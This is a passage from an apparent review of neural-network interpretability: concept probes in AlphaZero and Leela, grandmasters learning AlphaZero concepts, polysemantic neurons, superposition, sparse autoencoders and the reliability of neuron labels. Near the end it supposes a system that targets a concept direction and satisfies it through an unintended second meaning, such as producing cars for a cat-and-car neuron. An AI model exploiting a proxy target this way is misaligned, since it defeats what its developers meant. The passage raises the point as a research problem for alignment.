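The team also tried to predict the network's evaluation of a position from the concepts. When they used only the differences in the number of each kind of piece, the fitted weights settled after about 128,000 training steps close to the values that beginners learn: three pawns for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen. When they used six Stockfish terms instead, material mattered early in training, while king safety, mobility and threats became important from about 32,000 steps. These results show that the network's evaluation correlates with the concepts, but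 not how the network computes it.

Kramnik's assessment fits this order. Before he saw the other results, he studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. The 32,000-step version won all 100 of its games against the 16,000-step version, and he attributed this to a much better grasp of material. The 64,000-step version beat the 32,000-step version 79 times and lost once. He thought the main difference was king safety, because the earlier version underestimated its opponent's attacks and overestimated its own.

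People also learn chess in roughly this order, with material first and king safety later. But AlphaZero's opening play developed differently from that of humans. In the earliest recorded games, White nearly always opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, and players took centuries to adopt a wider range of first moves. AlphaZero started with no preference among the 20 possible first moves and gradually narrowed its choice.

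The probes could not decode a few concepts at any layer or stage of training, and they did poorly on others, such as the number of a player's pawns on the same colour of square as their bishop. Most of the difficult concepts involved pawns. The probing method may be partly responsible, because there are usually more pawns on the board than any other kind of piece, and a concept spread over many squares needs many weights, which the sparsity penalty discourages.

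For a few concepts, the score rose and then fell. In well-trained networks, Stockfish's terms for threats and material imbalance (which compares the mix of pieces each side has) were easiest to decode from early layers and much harder to decode from later ones. The network may use these concepts for an intermediate calculation and then discard them, or later layers may store them in a way that a weighted sum cannot read. The threats term also became harder to decode late in training, as AlphaZero grew stronger. A concept found in one layer of a half-trained network may therefore not be readable from that layer later in training.

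Outside researchers could not repeat the study on AlphaZero itself because DeepMind has not released the network. In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) instead used Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project in which volunteers contribute the computing power for self-play. They chose a series of Leela networks with almost the same design as AlphaZero's and probed for eight concepts, including mate threats and material advantage. The results were very similar to those for AlphaZero.

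### Twelve positions with a queen to capture

McGrath and colleagues also looked at the 0.05% of test positions in which a probe for Stockfish's total score was most wrong. The probe was for the tenth layer of the fully trained network, the first combination they tried. In 12 of these positions the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

The probable explanation is that the two programs divide the work between search and evaluation differently. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't need to account for a half-finished exchange of queens, because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through, so its network has to predict what will happen next. The two scores should therefore differ most in positions where one side has taken a queen and the other is about to take one back.

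The probe was fitted to predict Stockfish's score, but its prediction counted a capture for White that Stockfish's score left out. It was apparently tracking a related concept, something like "who is better once the obvious captures have happened". The two agree in most positions, and an *r*² above 0.75 did not show where they would disagree. Similarly, a probe for human values could match people's judgements on nearly every test case and still be badly wrong about one kind of situation.

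### Whether the probes found the concepts themselves

A high score means more for some concepts than for others. Whether a player is in check follows from the rules, and any program that plays well has to keep track of it. The result for the total score is also not very surprising, because Stockfish and AlphaZero both estimate who is winning, and two good estimates of the same thing will usually agree. King safety and threats are better tests, because Stockfish's programmers had to decide how much each kind of danger counts. But McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that scores for such concepts are hard to interpret. If the score for threats is low, the network may not detect them, or it may weigh them differently than Stockfish does.

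A high probe score can also be misleading. Stockfish's king safety term combines several simpler quantities, such as the number of attackers near the king and the pawns around it. If the network represented these quantities separately, a probe could combine them and score quite well, even if nothing in the network represented king safety as a whole.

A probe may also detect a confounder, something that occurs alongside the concept in the data without being the concept. McGrath and colleagues say that a probe cannot distinguish the two. For example, a king that has castled (moved to the side behind a row of pawns) is usually safer than one in the centre, so a probe for king safety might partly be detecting castling. Testing on new positions would not reveal this if castling and safety also occurred together there. The researchers saw a small case of this in a first-layer neuron that responds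 to a local pattern of pieces in the centre. Its activation also correlated with rooks in two distant corners, although that layer cannot connect the corners to the centre. The pattern mostly occurs in openings, before the rooks have moved.

Because the test positions came from human games, they contain whatever regularities human players create. The team had good reason to use them, since every version of the network then faced the same positions. *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022) studies chess on small boards, for which no archive of human games exists, and instead takes its positions from games between versions of its own networks. This replaces human players' habits in the data with those of the networks.

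The usual way to rule out a confounder is to change the concept and leave everything else alone, but this is often impossible on a chessboard. Suppose a queen is under attack but is also shielding its own king. Moving the queen to safety would put the king in check, so an experimenter cannot change one concept without changing the other. The alternative is to change the activations inside the network, but McGrath and colleagues worried that this might put the network into a state it never normally reaches and make its output meaningless. They made neither kind of intervention, so the AlphaZero probes show only that the concepts can be decoded. A study of the board game Hex, *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), did add tests of behaviour to its probes.

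### Searching without a list of concepts

A probe can only find a concept that someone has thought to test for. McGrath and colleagues partly addressed this with non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that looks for recurring patterns without labels. Each square has 256 non-negative activations in a given layer. The method approximates them as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, called factors, using only non-negative weights. The researchers used 36 factors for each of the 20 layers, 720 in all, and fitted them to 10,000 random positions. They then displayed each factor's weights on the board to see where it was active.

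Some factors made sense to a chess player. One in the first layer marked squares that a piece could reach by a diagonal move of up to three squares. Longer moves appeared only in later layers, because each layer combines information only from nearby squares. A factor in the third layer counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, which would help to calculate exchanges. Another seemed to mark good moves for the current player, such as capturing an undefended queen.

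No one chose these factors in advance, so they give better evidence than the probes do that the network organises positions in ways people can follow. But people still had to interpret them, and McGrath and colleagues said these interpretations would need a quantitative test. They could not explain most of the factors in the later layers. The probe scores had levelled off at around the tenth layer, and the researchers concluded that their list of concepts covered only the earlier part of the network. The later layers may be choosing the move, or computing things that were not on the list.

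Better methods have since found much more. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a newer Leela network. They trained extra networks, similar to sparse autoencoders, to split each layer's calculation into separate features. They then interpreted some of the features and checked each interpretation against an exact chess rule. One feature was active on every square holding an enemy knight and on no others. Another seemed to mark squares from which the enemy queen threatened checkmate. Its activations fitted the rule 67% of the time, but it was active in only 10% of the cases that fitted the rule. Many of the more complicated features were also fairly reliable when active but inactive in most of the cases that fitted their rule.

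Three chess players also rated each feature from 1 to 5 for the consistency of the squares and positions that activated it. The features from the main method averaged 4.15, and the network's own neurons averaged 2.05. Most of the readable concepts in this network are not in single neurons.

### Concepts that human players may not have

McGrath and colleagues ended by asking whether people could learn something new from AlphaZero. An overlapping team, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), investigated this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, first released in 2023. They looked for directions in the network's activations that might explain AlphaZero's plans. In a given position, AlphaZero's search chooses one line of play and rejects others. The team looked for sparse sets of weights that made the weighted sum of activations higher along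 the chosen line than along the rejected ones at each step. Because some plans aim to avoid something, the team also looked for directions with the opposite pattern.

This produced many candidates, which the team filtered with two tests. They first tested whether another network could learn each concept. They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then tested for novelty by trying to rebuild each remaining direction from the main patterns of activation in grandmasters' games, and again from those in AlphaZero's own games. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2% of the original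 set.

Four leading grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and attempted a new set based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
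| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since it involved only four players and about four puzzles per concept in each round. All four players studied AlphaZero's solutions, so there was no comparison group to show how much they would have improved from practice alone. The researchers also mention that the solutions may have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves. Grandmasters already look for such moves, but nobody knows how large the effect was.

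"Novel" here means only that a direction fits the activations from AlphaZero's games better than those from human games. A human player may still have had the idea. In one puzzle, White attacks with a bishop just to provoke Black into advancing a pawn near the king, then retreats. Several moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which works only because that pawn has moved. Players already know how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen, but this combination surprised the grandmaster who saw it. Schut and colleagues could describe the underlying concept only loosely, and they say it is unclear exactly what its examples have in common.

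AlphaZero has directions that affect how well a network plays and that experts can partly learn from examples, but nobody can define them. This is a difficulty for value pointing because, if a model's concept of what people want were similar, developers might have to judge it from a few dozen examples and would not know where it stopped matching their own concept.

### A chess model whose later layers match human concepts less well

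In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion from a different model, a 270-million-parameter transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that plays at grandmaster level without any search. Ruoss and colleagues trained it to predict Stockfish's evaluations of moves in positions from human games, not through self-play. It is therefore a weaker test than AlphaZero of whether human concepts appear without human data, and one might have expected it to match those concepts more closely.

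Lomasov's team probed for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away). In the early layers, the best probes were right up to about 85% of the time. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy was mostly between 50% and 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers describe the deeper layers as increasingly alien. But a lower score from a simple probe does not show that a concept has disappeared. As with threats in AlphaZero, the model may have finished using it or store it in a more complicated form.

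The researchers also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, so that memorised openings are no help. The principles of good play stay much the same, but the model plays far worse, closer to amateur level. Probes trained on ordinary chess also became less accurate. The paper's summary reports a fall of 10–20%, but its detailed results show smaller changes. The most accurate type of probe lost between 4 and 11 percentage points, with accuracy falling from about 84% to 72% for knight outposts and from 77% to 73% for control of the centre.

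Lomasov and colleagues take this as evidence that the model memorised patterns and did not learn the concepts, but the data are not enough to tell. The Chess960 set has only 240 positions, 40 for each concept, and the probes may themselves have learned patterns in ordinary chess that the model does not depend on. The most flexible of the three probe types was also the least accurate, even on ordinary chess. With enough examples it should have done about as well as the simpler ones, so a shortage of data probably lowered its scores.

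## Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

The chess players who rated the newer Leela network found its neurons much less consistent than the features extracted from it. One likely reason is that many neurons are polysemantic, Olah and colleagues' term for neurons that respond to several unrelated inputs. A neuron with several facets, such as CLIP's Spider-Man neuron, is not polysemantic, because the pictures and words that activate it all concern one subject.

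### The cat and car neuron

The best-known example is a neuron in Inception v1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. An obvious explanation is that it detects something these share, such as the slight resemblance between headlights and eyes. If so, the neuron would have a single, unexpected meaning.

Olah's team used feature visualisation to check whether the neuron needed just two bright spots. If so, the images should have contained little else, but they showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and the shiny front of a car. Goh and colleagues point out that the cat's head was complete and coherent. They concluded that the neuron does respond to "cat or car".

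Nick Cammarata, who was on both teams and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, no longer believes this. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata says the standard examples of polysemantic neurons in image networks are errors. According to a news report on the essay, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape found in both cats and cars. This may be compatible with the pictures, because feature visualisation shows only the finished neuron. The neuron could have begun by detecting V shapes and come to respond to whiskers and chrome later in training.

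Polysemantic neurons also make it harder to follow a network's calculation. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, a single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and an analyst can't consider them one at a time.

### Conjoined neurons in CLIP

About a fifth of the CLIP neurons that Goh's team sampled were polysemantic, and some of these had suspicious links between their meanings. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, another to Christmas and "ass", and a third to actors and velociraptors. In each case the words share some letters. Goh's team calls a neuron "conjoined" when its subjects overlap superficially in one facet, here spelling, and it then responds to other facets of each.

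The team had several guesses about the cause. The neuron might be left over from an early stage of training, when CLIP could not yet tell the words apart. CLIP might still confuse them in some cases, such as very large lettering. Sharing a neuron might also be an efficient way to pack concepts into a layer. The team hadn't ruled out coincidence either, since each subject has so many facets that some are bound to overlap.

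### How a layer can hold more concepts than it has neurons

Packing became the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons in general. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a small network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. They called this superposition. In their usage, a feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not people have a word for it.

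In one experiment, a network was trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. Some features mattered more than others, and the team varied how often the features were present. When the features were always present, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

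Suppose the five features are cat, violin, snow, bridge and banana. Their arrows are 72° apart and all have length 1. To read off a feature, the network takes the weighted sum along its arrow. Arrows 72° apart overlap a little, so a picture of a cat gives a reading of 1 for "cat" but also 0.31 for "violin":

| Reading | Cat only | Cat and violin | Cat and snow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 1.00 | 1.31 | 0.19 |
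| Violin | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.62 |
| Snow | −0.81 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| Bridge | −0.81 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| Banana | 0.31 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

These false readings are called interference, and the network can filter out the small ones. If it subtracts 0.31 from every reading and replaces negative results with zero, only "cat" stays above zero in the first column, and only "cat" and "violin" in the second. But the filter fails for a cat in the snow, because the two arrows partly cancel and their sum points towards "violin", which is the only reading left after the subtraction.

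How much this matters depends on how often it happens. "Bridge" causes the same trouble for "cat" as "snow" does. If each feature appears independently in one picture in ten, 19% of the pictures with a cat also contain snow or a bridge. If each appears in one picture in a hundred, only 2% do. So the network can represent three extra features with only occasional mistakes if the features are rare, but it would make mistakes constantly if they were always present.

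A layer with *n* neurons can have at most *n* directions exactly at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A real layer with thousands of neurons could in principle store a huge number of features with very little overlap between any two.

Training will not necessarily give the cleanest directions to the features people care about most. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while safety-critical features may need cleaner directions. But according to work described in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a network uses limited space best when its less important features share it, where a feature's importance is how much it helps reduce training error. A moral consideration that seldom helps predict the next word might therefore share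 its space with many other features.

Superposition would explain why neurons are polysemantic. If the two dimensions in the example are two neurons, each neuron responds to several of the five features, however the pentagon is rotated. But *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* mentions evidence that polysemantic neurons can also arise incidentally, from noise or from a training penalty that favours sparse activations. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far results from such tiny networks apply to real ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

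### Whether the network has failed to separate the concepts

Polysemantic neurons appear to be evidence against a network having learned human concepts. People easily tell cats from cars, so if one neuron responds to both, the network seems not to have learned either concept as people have it.

The usual reply is to look for concepts in directions rather than in single neurons. In the pentagon, each of the five features has its own direction, even though neither neuron is dedicated to a single feature. As some evidence for this in real language models, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues, who found many polysemantic neurons but could cleanly recover concepts from combinations of a few of them. Wentworth's idea of a simple embedding allows for this, since a direction qualifies as one just as a neuron does.

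Another reply is that the network is too small. Elhage and colleagues tentatively define a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably give a neuron of its own. On this view, a neuron responds to both cats and cars because the network has too few neurons, and a larger network would separate the two. Elhage and colleagues admit that the definition is slightly circular. It also makes the reply hard to refute, because whenever a network fails to separate two things, someone can say that a larger one would. Even if that is true, developers have to aim at a concept in the network they have.

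The reply about directions is easier to test, but researchers still have to find the directions. If a layer holds many thousands of overlapping features, researchers can't train a probe for each one and need a method that doesn't start from a list of features.

### Sparse autoencoders and their mixed record

This was the purpose of sparse autoencoders. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and used this method to look for a better one. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that takes a layer's list of activations *x* and tries to rebuild it as a sum of directions:

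*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

There are usually many more directions *d* than neurons. The strengths *f* are never negative, and training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt list plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths. As with the sparse probes for AlphaZero, the penalty pushes most strengths to zero, so the autoencoder has to describe each input with a few directions. If the layer stores many rare features in superposition, these directions should match those features.

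*Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that many of the directions are much closer to having a single meaning than individual neurons are, and that some affect the model's behaviour when researchers change them. But the autoencoder's version of a layer leaves a lot out. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the loss by replacing a layer's activations in a language model with the autoencoder's version. The model's predictions usually became as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, agreed that this seemed true but thought the autoencoders could still be useful, and said that nobody really knew how to judge their quality.

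By 2025 it was clear that the usual scores for sparse autoencoders often could not distinguish features a model had learned from artefacts of the method, which can appear even when the model's weights are still random. So a direction with a convincing label might not be something the model had learned. The autoencoder might also have missed a concept the model did use. Both are serious problems for anyone who wants to find a concept of human values and aim at it.

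### The return to neurons in 2026

Cammarata's essay argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata says the field had very little direct evidence of superposition in real networks. The main example, from *Zoom In*, was a circuit in Inception v1 that appeared to spread a car feature across dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata, who helped find the circuit, now says that no later neuron recovers the car feature, and knows of no other published example.

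To find out why Inception v1 looked so messy, Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The original network had almost no readable neurons in its last layer, but Cammarata found 99–100% of the last-layer neurons in the new one easy to interpret. Versions covering a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. A smaller version might have one neuron for all cars, where a larger one had several for different kinds of car. This supports the idea that larger networks draw finer distinctions, but it suggests that a network with too few neurons merges related things rather than mixing unrelated ones.

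For language models, the essay relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Neurons in such models can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata counts each sign separately, as a "pole". Roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and Cammarata did not yet understand the other 2–4%. A neuron with one meaning when positive and an unrelated one when negative can therefore count as two poles with one job each. The figures also depend on the threshold for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one job. Cammarata asks readers to treat them as a rough guide.

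Cammarata attributes most of the remaining untidiness to what the essay calls recursive generalisation, an idea that goes back to the discussion of conjoined neurons in CLIP. A neuron develops new meanings from old ones during training. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the first and last meanings would probably call them unrelated.

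*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper co-written by Cammarata, tested similar claims more systematically on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the main groups of neurons to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The researchers then traced what drives each neuron and how later parts of the model use its output, and grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron, which let another model distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers still call some neurons genuinely polysemantic.

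Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, studied what a neuron adds to the output, whereas most earlier work studied what activates it. In a transformer, each neuron adds one fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to a running total called the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer. Shone and Dunlap identified the words that each list makes more likely, then tested the results by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

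One of their examples is a neuron in Llama 3.1 that responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, because the tool is called John the Ripper. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, which are as unrelated as cats and cars. Their measure counts it as tidy because it has a single output, but that output is a name, not a person.

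These results weaken the old view that neurons are hopeless to interpret, and they agree with what Arora and colleagues found about sparsity. They do not show that models are easy to understand. In the news report on Cammarata's essay, Chris Potts of Stanford calls it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of the best models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. For each word or word fragment, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. An analyst would therefore have many labels to read even if every neuron had a clear one.

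Both sides may be partly right about where superposition occurs. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, which has to carry far more features than it has dimensions, but not in the MLP neurons, where the interference would be too damaging. If that is correct, a neuron's label might be fairly reliable, but a direction that a probe finds in the residual stream would still overlap with many others.

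### Aiming at something with a second meaning

A concept that is good enough for recognition may be a poor target. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but change a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. A few false alarms may not matter much in a detector, but in a target they are additional ways to succeed. A system that tried to activate the cat and car neuron could succeed with either a cat or a car, and it would produce cars if they were easier to obtain. Cammarata's explanation of the neuron doesn't help here, because a neuron for V shapes is still not a neuron for cats, even though it has one meaning.

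Rare second meanings are especially easy to miss. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. A developer who checked a few hundred ordinary examples might never see a tornado and could reasonably label the neuron "Colorado". But a system that searches for the strongest possible activation isn't limited to ordinary examples. Tigges's team found that, given a neuron's description, they could write text that activated it more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments. Nobody had checked the neuron's label at activations that high, because no example in the collection had reached them.

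Using a direction instead of a neuron does not solve the problem if directions overlap. In the pentagon, a violin alone gives a filtered "violin" reading of 0.69, while a cat and snow together, each at twice the normal strength, give 0.93. A system that maximised the reading would select the cat and snow over the violin, even though the direction is exactly the one the network uses for violins and the reading is right in nearly every picture.

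## Selective reporting of interpretable neurons

Goh and colleagues chose the Spider-Man neuron, the Trump neuron and the others in their gallery from a layer of about 2,560 neurons. These examples are weak evidence about the layer as a whole. Even if only one in a hundred of its neurons were interpretable, there would still be about 25 to show, enough to fill several of the families the team used to group them.

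Leavitt and Morcos criticised this kind of evidence in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), five months before the CLIP findings appeared. They argue that the field relies too much on intuition, and that a striking picture can give people a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it represents the network faithfully. Researchers who inspect pictures by eye may pick out the ones that fit what they already believe, perhaps without meaning to, and may read those beliefs into the pictures, as people do with Rorschach inkblots. The pictures can mislead even about a single neuron. If a neuron responds to random static, for example, the image that activates it most might be a plain grey square.

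Leavitt and Morcos consider the claim that a network will contain some neurons selective for a feature a weak prediction. Finding a few proves little without an estimate of how many to expect by chance. A stronger hypothesis would be that switching off curve-selective neurons lowers the network's accuracy on round objects, and that switching off the more selective ones lowers it more. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), newer work based on interventions comes closer to this standard. But a testable claim would also need a unit with a stable role and clear criteria for success or failure, which are often hard to provide with current methods.

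### A sample of 50 neurons

Goh's team did give a figure for the layer as a whole, in a footnote. They checked a sample of 50 neurons and judged 38 of them (76%) interpretable, 9 (18%) polysemantic but with interpretable facets, and 3 (6%) uninterpretable. If they drew the neurons at random, the uncertainty in the first figure is easy to calculate:

standard error = √(0.76 × 0.24 / 50) ≈ 0.060

95% confidence interval = 0.76 ± 1.96 × 0.060 ≈ 0.64 to 0.88

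This is the 64–88% interval that the team reported. Even its lower end is far above one in a hundred, so if the judgements were sound, the sample rules out a rate that low, which the gallery could not do.

The interval accounts for chance in which neurons the team drew, but not for mistakes in judging them. The researchers judged the neurons themselves, using feature visualisations and the pictures and words that activated each neuron most. They did not report how often they would have found a meaning in a random set of pictures, which would have shown how lenient they were.

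The sample also covers only the last convolutional layer. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) found that people understood units in later layers better than those in earlier layers in two CLIP-type networks, so 76% may be too high for the whole network. Goh's team focused on a mid-sized model and had trouble getting feature visualisation to work on the largest ones, for reasons they could not identify. The sample is therefore not evidence that the largest models are just as readable, though they may be.

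### Precision and recall

Goh and colleagues disclosed some of their choices. For each emotion neuron, they used a search program to find text that matched it as strongly as possible, such as "love a smile like this" for the happiness neuron. They said they had cherry-picked these examples from a set of 28. For each neuron in the gallery, they also chose whichever kind of feature visualisation illustrated it best.

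They also warned that their plots of what activates a neuron at each strength show its precision but not its recall. Precision is the share of strongly activating pictures that show the neuron's subject. Recall is the share of all pictures of the subject that activate the neuron strongly. Suppose a collection of a million pictures includes 1,000 of Donald Trump, and 100 pictures activate the Trump neuron strongly. If 92 of those 100 show Trump, the precision is 92%, but the recall is only 9.2%, because the collection has 1,000 pictures of him. The plot would hardly show the other 908 pictures of Trump.

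Lin and colleagues' feature for checkmate threats by the enemy queen had the same problem, with a recall far below its precision.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use a small example to show why both figures matter. A neuron activates for pets, and the test set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The table scores four possible labels. It follows Goh's usage of "precision" and "recall", which Oikarinen and colleagues swap because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity. Overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

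| Label | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The three pictures that activate the neuron can't by themselves show whether it responds to pets or to all animals, because both labels fit all three. A gallery of the pictures that activate a neuron most strongly has the same limitation. Overlap does separate the two labels, but it is a strict measure. The airplane unit that Bau and colleagues found scored only 9%.

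### Labels that change with the dataset

A label may also depend on which collection the examples came from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model from Google, using 624,712 sentences from four collections. For each neuron, they looked at the ten sentences in each collection that activated it most. In questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meanings of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In online novels, they were about people taking out things like a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who used only one of these collections would probably have labeled the neuron confidently.

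To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences. They did not know whether the sentences were the ones that most strongly activated some neuron or direction, or were chosen at random.

| Where the ten sentences came from | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
| --- | --- |
| The strongest for a neuron | 20 of 25 |
| The strongest for a random direction | 27 of 33 |
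| Chosen at random | 4 of 29 |

The patterns were mostly real, since random sentences seldom had them. But neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each across the four collections, and random directions produced patterns just as often as neurons did. The main explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be near one another and share a topic, which depends on what the collection contains. The annotators probably contributed too, since one found 40 patterns in 25 sets and another found 23 in 40.

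The BERT result doesn't apply directly to CLIP. The "neurons" in the BERT study were the 768 numbers in the final layer's output, and some of their associations held in all four collections, mostly those with common words such as "can" and "is". Goh's team took the pictures for their detailed plots from the same source as CLIP's training data, not from one narrow part of it. They also tested neurons with generated images and written words, and a label that fits the results of all these tests is less likely to be an accident of one collection. But when they compared neurons with random directions, they reported only an impression that the neurons were more interpretable. If their judges had found meanings in 80% of random directions, as Bolukbasi's annotators did, the figure of 76% for neurons would be little evidence that neurons are more interpretable than other directions.

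Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. Their paper has also encouraged researchers to look beyond the examples that produce the strongest activations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), for instance, cites it as a reason to sample images from ten intervals across each feature's range of activations.

### Whether people can predict a neuron's response

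People who understand what a neuron responds to should be able to predict its response to new pictures. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on Inception v1. Participants saw images that strongly activated one channel, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. Guessing would give 50%. Participants were right 82% of the time after seeing feature visualisations and 92% of the time after seeing ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline.

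The study also compared channels that researchers had picked for being easy to interpret with channels chosen at random. Participants did only slightly better on the hand-picked ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is some evidence that published examples are not much easier to interpret than the rest. But only 33 people took part across the two experiments, so the researchers could have missed a moderate difference.

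Participants had an easy task, because one photograph was among those that activated the unit most strongly and the other was among those that activated it most weakly. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) set a harder one in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They covered part of a photograph with a square, in two different places, and asked which version would activate the unit more. People who had seen feature visualisations were right about 67% of the time, about the same as people who had seen other kinds of example. That was only about seven percentage points better than people who had seen no examples, who were right 60% of the time, presumably because they guessed that covering the main object would matter most.

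The 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues was much larger, with over 1,900 participants and 767 randomly chosen units from nine networks. When the test pictures were extreme, people who had seen example photographs were right about 80% of the time for every network. The newest designs did slightly worse than Inception v1, the oldest. For two networks, one of them a CLIP-type model, the researchers then used less extreme test pictures, starting with ones that still activated the unit more than 99% of pictures do. Accuracy fell sharply for people who had seen photographs and almost to chance for people who had seen feature visualisations. People had evidently learned something about each unit's strongest responses and much less about the rest.

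### Scoring explanations automatically

Tests with people are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in Inception v1 would cost about $25,000. For language models, researchers now often automate the tests. One model writes an explanation of a neuron, and another uses it to predict the neuron's activations. The explanation's score measures how well the predictions match the actual activations.

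Many of these scores are unreliable. Oikarinen and colleagues ran two tests on 18 ways of scoring an explanation, each starting from a correct label for a unit. In one, they made the label too narrow by randomly removing half of the examples it applied to. In the other, they made it too broad by adding false examples until it applied to twice as many inputs. A good score should drop in both cases, but only five of the 18 passed both tests. Scores based only on the inputs that activated a unit strongly did not drop for any unit when the label became too broad, just as the pet neuron's three pictures also fit the label "animal".

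A common compromise is to test an explanation on a mixture of strongly activating inputs and random ones. This test also tends to favour labels that are too broad, especially for units that are rarely active. A random passage seldom mentions any animal, so the label "animals" would separate passages about pets from random ones nearly as well as "pets" would. Some of the neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested against random text could therefore be too broad despite their high accuracy.

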